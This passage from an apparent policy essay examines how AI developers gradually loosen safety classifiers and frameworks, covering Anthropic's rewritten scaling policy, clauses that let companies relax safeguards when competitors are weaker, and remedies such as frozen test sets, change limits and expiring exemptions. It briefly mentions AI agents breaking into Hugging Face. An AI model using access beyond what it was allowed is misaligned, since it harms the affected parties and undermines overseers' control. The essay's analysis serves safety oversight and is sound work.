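The third premise describes a real mistake, but a period without accidents is still some evidence of safety. Suppose a team loosens a cutoff and thinks it equally likely that the change will cause, on average, one serious harm a year or one every 20 years. After three months without any harm, the probability of the worse case falls from 50% to about 44%. That is not nearly enough to justify loosening the cutoff again, and it is almost no evidence at all if harms usually take more than three months to come to light.

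On the fourth premise, the nuclear industry offers an example of a fixed reference point. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) report that the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, based on the risks that people accept in ordinary life. They argue that elected representatives, regulators and experts settled such limits through public deliberation, whereas AI companies are choosing their own. The companies' choices are also vague. None of the twelve company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored reached 25% for defining how much risk the company would tolerate.

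The best counterexample is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). For models that could help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". This is a useful fixed reference point, but the policy doesn't name a test for comparing new classifiers with the initial ones. Suppose an initial classifier stopped 95% of attacks in 2025 but would stop only 70% of today's attacks because attacks have improved. A new classifier that also stopped 70% of today's attacks would be as robust as the old one, yet attackers would succeed six times as often as in 2025.

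The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months that discusses noteworthy changes to its safeguards since the previous one. Anthropic should try to make sure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. The reports are better than no record, but a series of small changes could still add up unnoticed, as under the European Code.

### Anthropic's rewritten policy

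A company can loosen its safety policy as well as its classifiers. Anthropic's first policy committed it to particular safeguards if its models reached particular capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the commitment to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. Anthropic argued that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.

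Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, describes another problem with the old policy. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. The policy would then have required protection against state-backed attackers, and he saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without pausing development or coming close to it. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result, but GovAI notes that such an incentive could give a misleading picture of the risk.

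Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, so the story helps his case. The story is still good evidence that the pressure existed, because few companies would want to publicize that pressure. It also shows how a strict rule can backfire. If crossing a threshold has drastic consequences, people have a reason to conclude that a model hasn't crossed it, much as NASA concluded that a cracked blade hadn't failed.

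The new policy removes some of that pressure because Anthropic can now report that a risk is high without having promised to stop. This should make honest reports easier to write, but it also makes them less useful for slowing the company down. How much the public has lost depends on whether Anthropic would have paused under the old policy. Karnofsky doesn't believe any leading AI company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy.

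Some people had relied on the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz lists the abandoned commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. In the online discussion of Karnofsky's essay, a critic recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it. Karnofsky responds to such complaints by saying that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but he accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

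Anthropic decided on this rewrite as a whole and explained it at length, so it was not drift. A smaller change in October 2024 is harder to classify. Anthropic had promised to test its models every three months and had finished one round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushed testing gives worse results. That is a good reason, because hurried testers may fail to discover what a model can do. But a two-week grace period would also have covered a three-day delay, and with the longer interval a dangerous capability could go unnoticed for up to three more months.

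Other companies have explained their changes less well. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders attack its safeguards, but by August it said in its framework only that it "may" give outside testers certain documents. Google DeepMind's older framework defined one threshold partly by the example of a doubling of the rate of AI progress in 2020–2024, while the next version, in September 2025, referred only to a substantial acceleration over historical rates. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced that version as the company's most comprehensive approach yet. It may well cover more risks while being less exact about some of them. As Stelling and colleagues point out, a company may also improve its internal practice while simplifying what it publishes, but outsiders can't tell whether it has without a log of changes and reasons.

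### Clauses about competitors

Some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if its competitors are less careful. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that applies when another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only under certain conditions. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. Stelling and colleagues found related provisions in other frameworks.

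| Framework | What weaker competitors allow | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Lower required safeguards | OpenAI confirms the competitor's release, says publicly that it is adjusting, finds no meaningful increase in overall risk, and stays more protective than the competitor |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Justify a release by how little risk it adds compared with competitors' models | No method specified |
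| Anthropic, before 2026 | Lower required safeguards | Anthropic acknowledges the overall risk and urges the US government to act |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Go ahead although the risk from the whole industry is high | Anthropic explains the comparison; its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust approve if the argument plays a major role |

OpenAI's conditions are the most detailed, and they would prevent the worst outcome, in which companies keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a careless rival's stop 60%. OpenAI could lower its rate to 61%, but not to 60%. A third company with the same clause could do the same, but neither could use the other to justify going below 60%. Standards would fall to just above those of the least careful developer and stay there unless that developer got worse.

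A fall from 95% to 61% would still be very bad, so the requirement that overall risk must not meaningfully increase matters a great deal. OpenAI itself judges whether that requirement is met. A judgement that it is met would probably be right for a criminal who already uses the careless rival's model, but it could be wrong for one who has never heard of the rival or whom the rival has banned.

The argument for such clauses is that rigid standards put careful companies at a disadvantage. Stelling and colleagues cite the Frontier Model Forum's concern that fixed thresholds could hurt a developer if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. If customers then move to those competitors, the developer's strict safeguards protect fewer people. This is a real problem, but it justifies loosening a safeguard only where users are actually leaving and the safeguard no longer stops much harm.

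Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July and still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Some of these can also push standards up. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, it will match or exceed their safety measures, delaying its own models if necessary. This commitment is easy to escape because a single reckless competitor is enough to leave the condition unmet.

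### Why a good developer may keep loosening

A developer may loosen its safeguards repeatedly without having made a mistake. At launch, it doesn't know how attackers will use a new model or how often its classifiers will annoy people. It makes sense to start strict and loosen as evidence comes in, because the developer can relax safeguards that prove too strict but can't take back what the model has already told an attacker.

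Anthropic turned on stronger protections for one of its models in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Fable 5 also launched with stricter classifiers than Anthropic wanted to keep. In such cases, the developer may have planned from the start to loosen the protections later.

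Loosening can also be right when another safeguard improves. Suppose a developer considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false positive, so its classifier blocks any request with at least about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. The developer then builds a monitor that stops 90% of misses before they do damage. A miss is now only about 100 times as bad on average, so the developer should raise the cutoff to about 1%. This holds only while the monitor keeps working that well. If the monitoring team later cuts its alerts, someone has to remember that the classifier's cutoff depended on those alerts.

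Settings do not always move in one direction. Uber removed its braking delay after a fatal crash, and OpenAI greatly extended its monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Both changes came after harm, which fits the theories of drift. But Tesla disabled rolling stops before it knew of any collision they had caused, because a regulator had asked about them. Companies can also make safeguards too strict after an accident, when nobody wants to be responsible for the next one.

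Drift is easy to see after an accident. Rasmussen observed that people almost never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can protest simply by working to rule. Investigators can therefore nearly always find somebody who departed from a procedure. Suppose they found years of gradual loosening before nine out of ten disasters. If eight out of ten similar organisations without a disaster had loosened their rules in the same way, this finding would barely help predict which organisation would fail next.

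Research on drift has mostly lacked that comparison. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation in which organisations under pressure to perform better move towards the safety boundary. The simulation shows that Rasmussen's theory is coherent, but because it was built from that theory, it can't show how often real organisations behave this way. Feynman's study of the shuttle's engines is somewhat better evidence, because he found loosened rules in a part that had not failed. But he was still studying the same agency, just after it had lost a crew.

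It would help to know which proposed changes to AI safeguards a developer rejected, because a list of only the adopted changes can't show whether its tests were strict enough. If the developer tested 20 looser settings and adopted 14, the tests could probably have stopped a bad one. If it adopted all 20, all the proposals may have been good, or the tests may have been too easy to pass.

### How the remedies would work

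Rasmussen doubted that adding a bigger margin would work for long, because people under pressure tend to use it up. He thought safety campaigns helped only while somebody kept up the effort. In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, he called instead for visible indicators of where safe conditions end.

A developer could make misses more visible by adding known harmful requests to live traffic, as airports insert pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners check. Every morning, the team would then see the number of misses next to the number of complaints. The planted requests would have to resemble real attacks, and the system would have to discard any dangerous answers.

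With a frozen test set, the developer runs every later version of the safeguard on the same requests it used at launch. Suppose a looser cutoff raises the miss rate from 5% to 6%. On the same 1,000 harmful requests, the developer would see about 10 extra misses and could examine each one. If it used 1,000 new requests each time, the number of misses could easily change by 10 through chance alone.

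A fixed set of test attacks goes out of date as attackers invent new methods. Engineers may also train the classifier on the set, deliberately or not, until its score on the set no longer shows how well it works. An outside body could keep part of the set secret. The developer should also add new attacks every few months and test the launch version of the safeguard on them. Otherwise it can't tell whether a rise in misses comes from weaker safeguards or stronger attacks.

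If six changes each raise the number of misses by 10%, the total rises by 77%. A limit on total change since launch, such as a rule that misses may never exceed the launch level by more than 25%, would allow two such changes and stop the third. The engineers could still ask for a higher limit, but somebody would then have to decide whether to allow the whole increase since launch.

The limit should apply to misses, not to the cutoff or the number of blocked requests. A developer with a better classifier could then block far fewer harmless requests without using up any of its allowance. Even a constant miss rate may be too high if the model has become more dangerous, so each major new model needs a fresh decision about the limit. The limit works badly if the launch setting was a poor guess, and a company that expects such a limit has a reason to launch with looser settings.

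Loosening a classifier should require stricter approval than tightening it. One engineer on night duty should be able to tighten it when a new jailbreak appears, while loosening can wait for test results and a second signature from someone whose bonus doesn't depend on usage. Anthropic already requires extra approval for some decisions that rest on comparisons with competitors, but that rule concerns its risk reports, not each change to a cutoff. Karnofsky also describes a useful informal check. When staff discuss changing the classifiers, somebody often points out that they will have to explain the change in the next safeguards report update.

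People can get around this remedy by calling a loosening something else, such as retraining, tidying the rules or fixing a bug. The stricter procedure should therefore apply to any change that increases misses in testing, whatever it is called. Restrictions can also pile up, because each is easy to add and hard to remove. A temporary restriction should lapse after, say, 30 days unless someone shows that it is still needed.

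**Expiry dates for exceptions.** Suppose a developer exempts a laboratory from its biology classifier for a six-month vaccine project. The project ends, the staff change, and nobody remembers the exemption. The laboratory stays exempt unless the exemption has an expiry date, which restores the normal safeguard without anyone having to remember it.

Renewals can become a formality, especially if 200 exemptions expire in the same week. Feynman saw a similar problem in NASA's flight reviews, where officials often accepted a risk because they had flown with it before. To renew an exemption, a laboratory should have to show that it still needs the access and that the same people control it, because having had no trouble so far proves very little. The developer should ask for this evidence a few weeks before the deadline, so that it has time to check the answers and the laboratory doesn't lose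 access halfway through an experiment.
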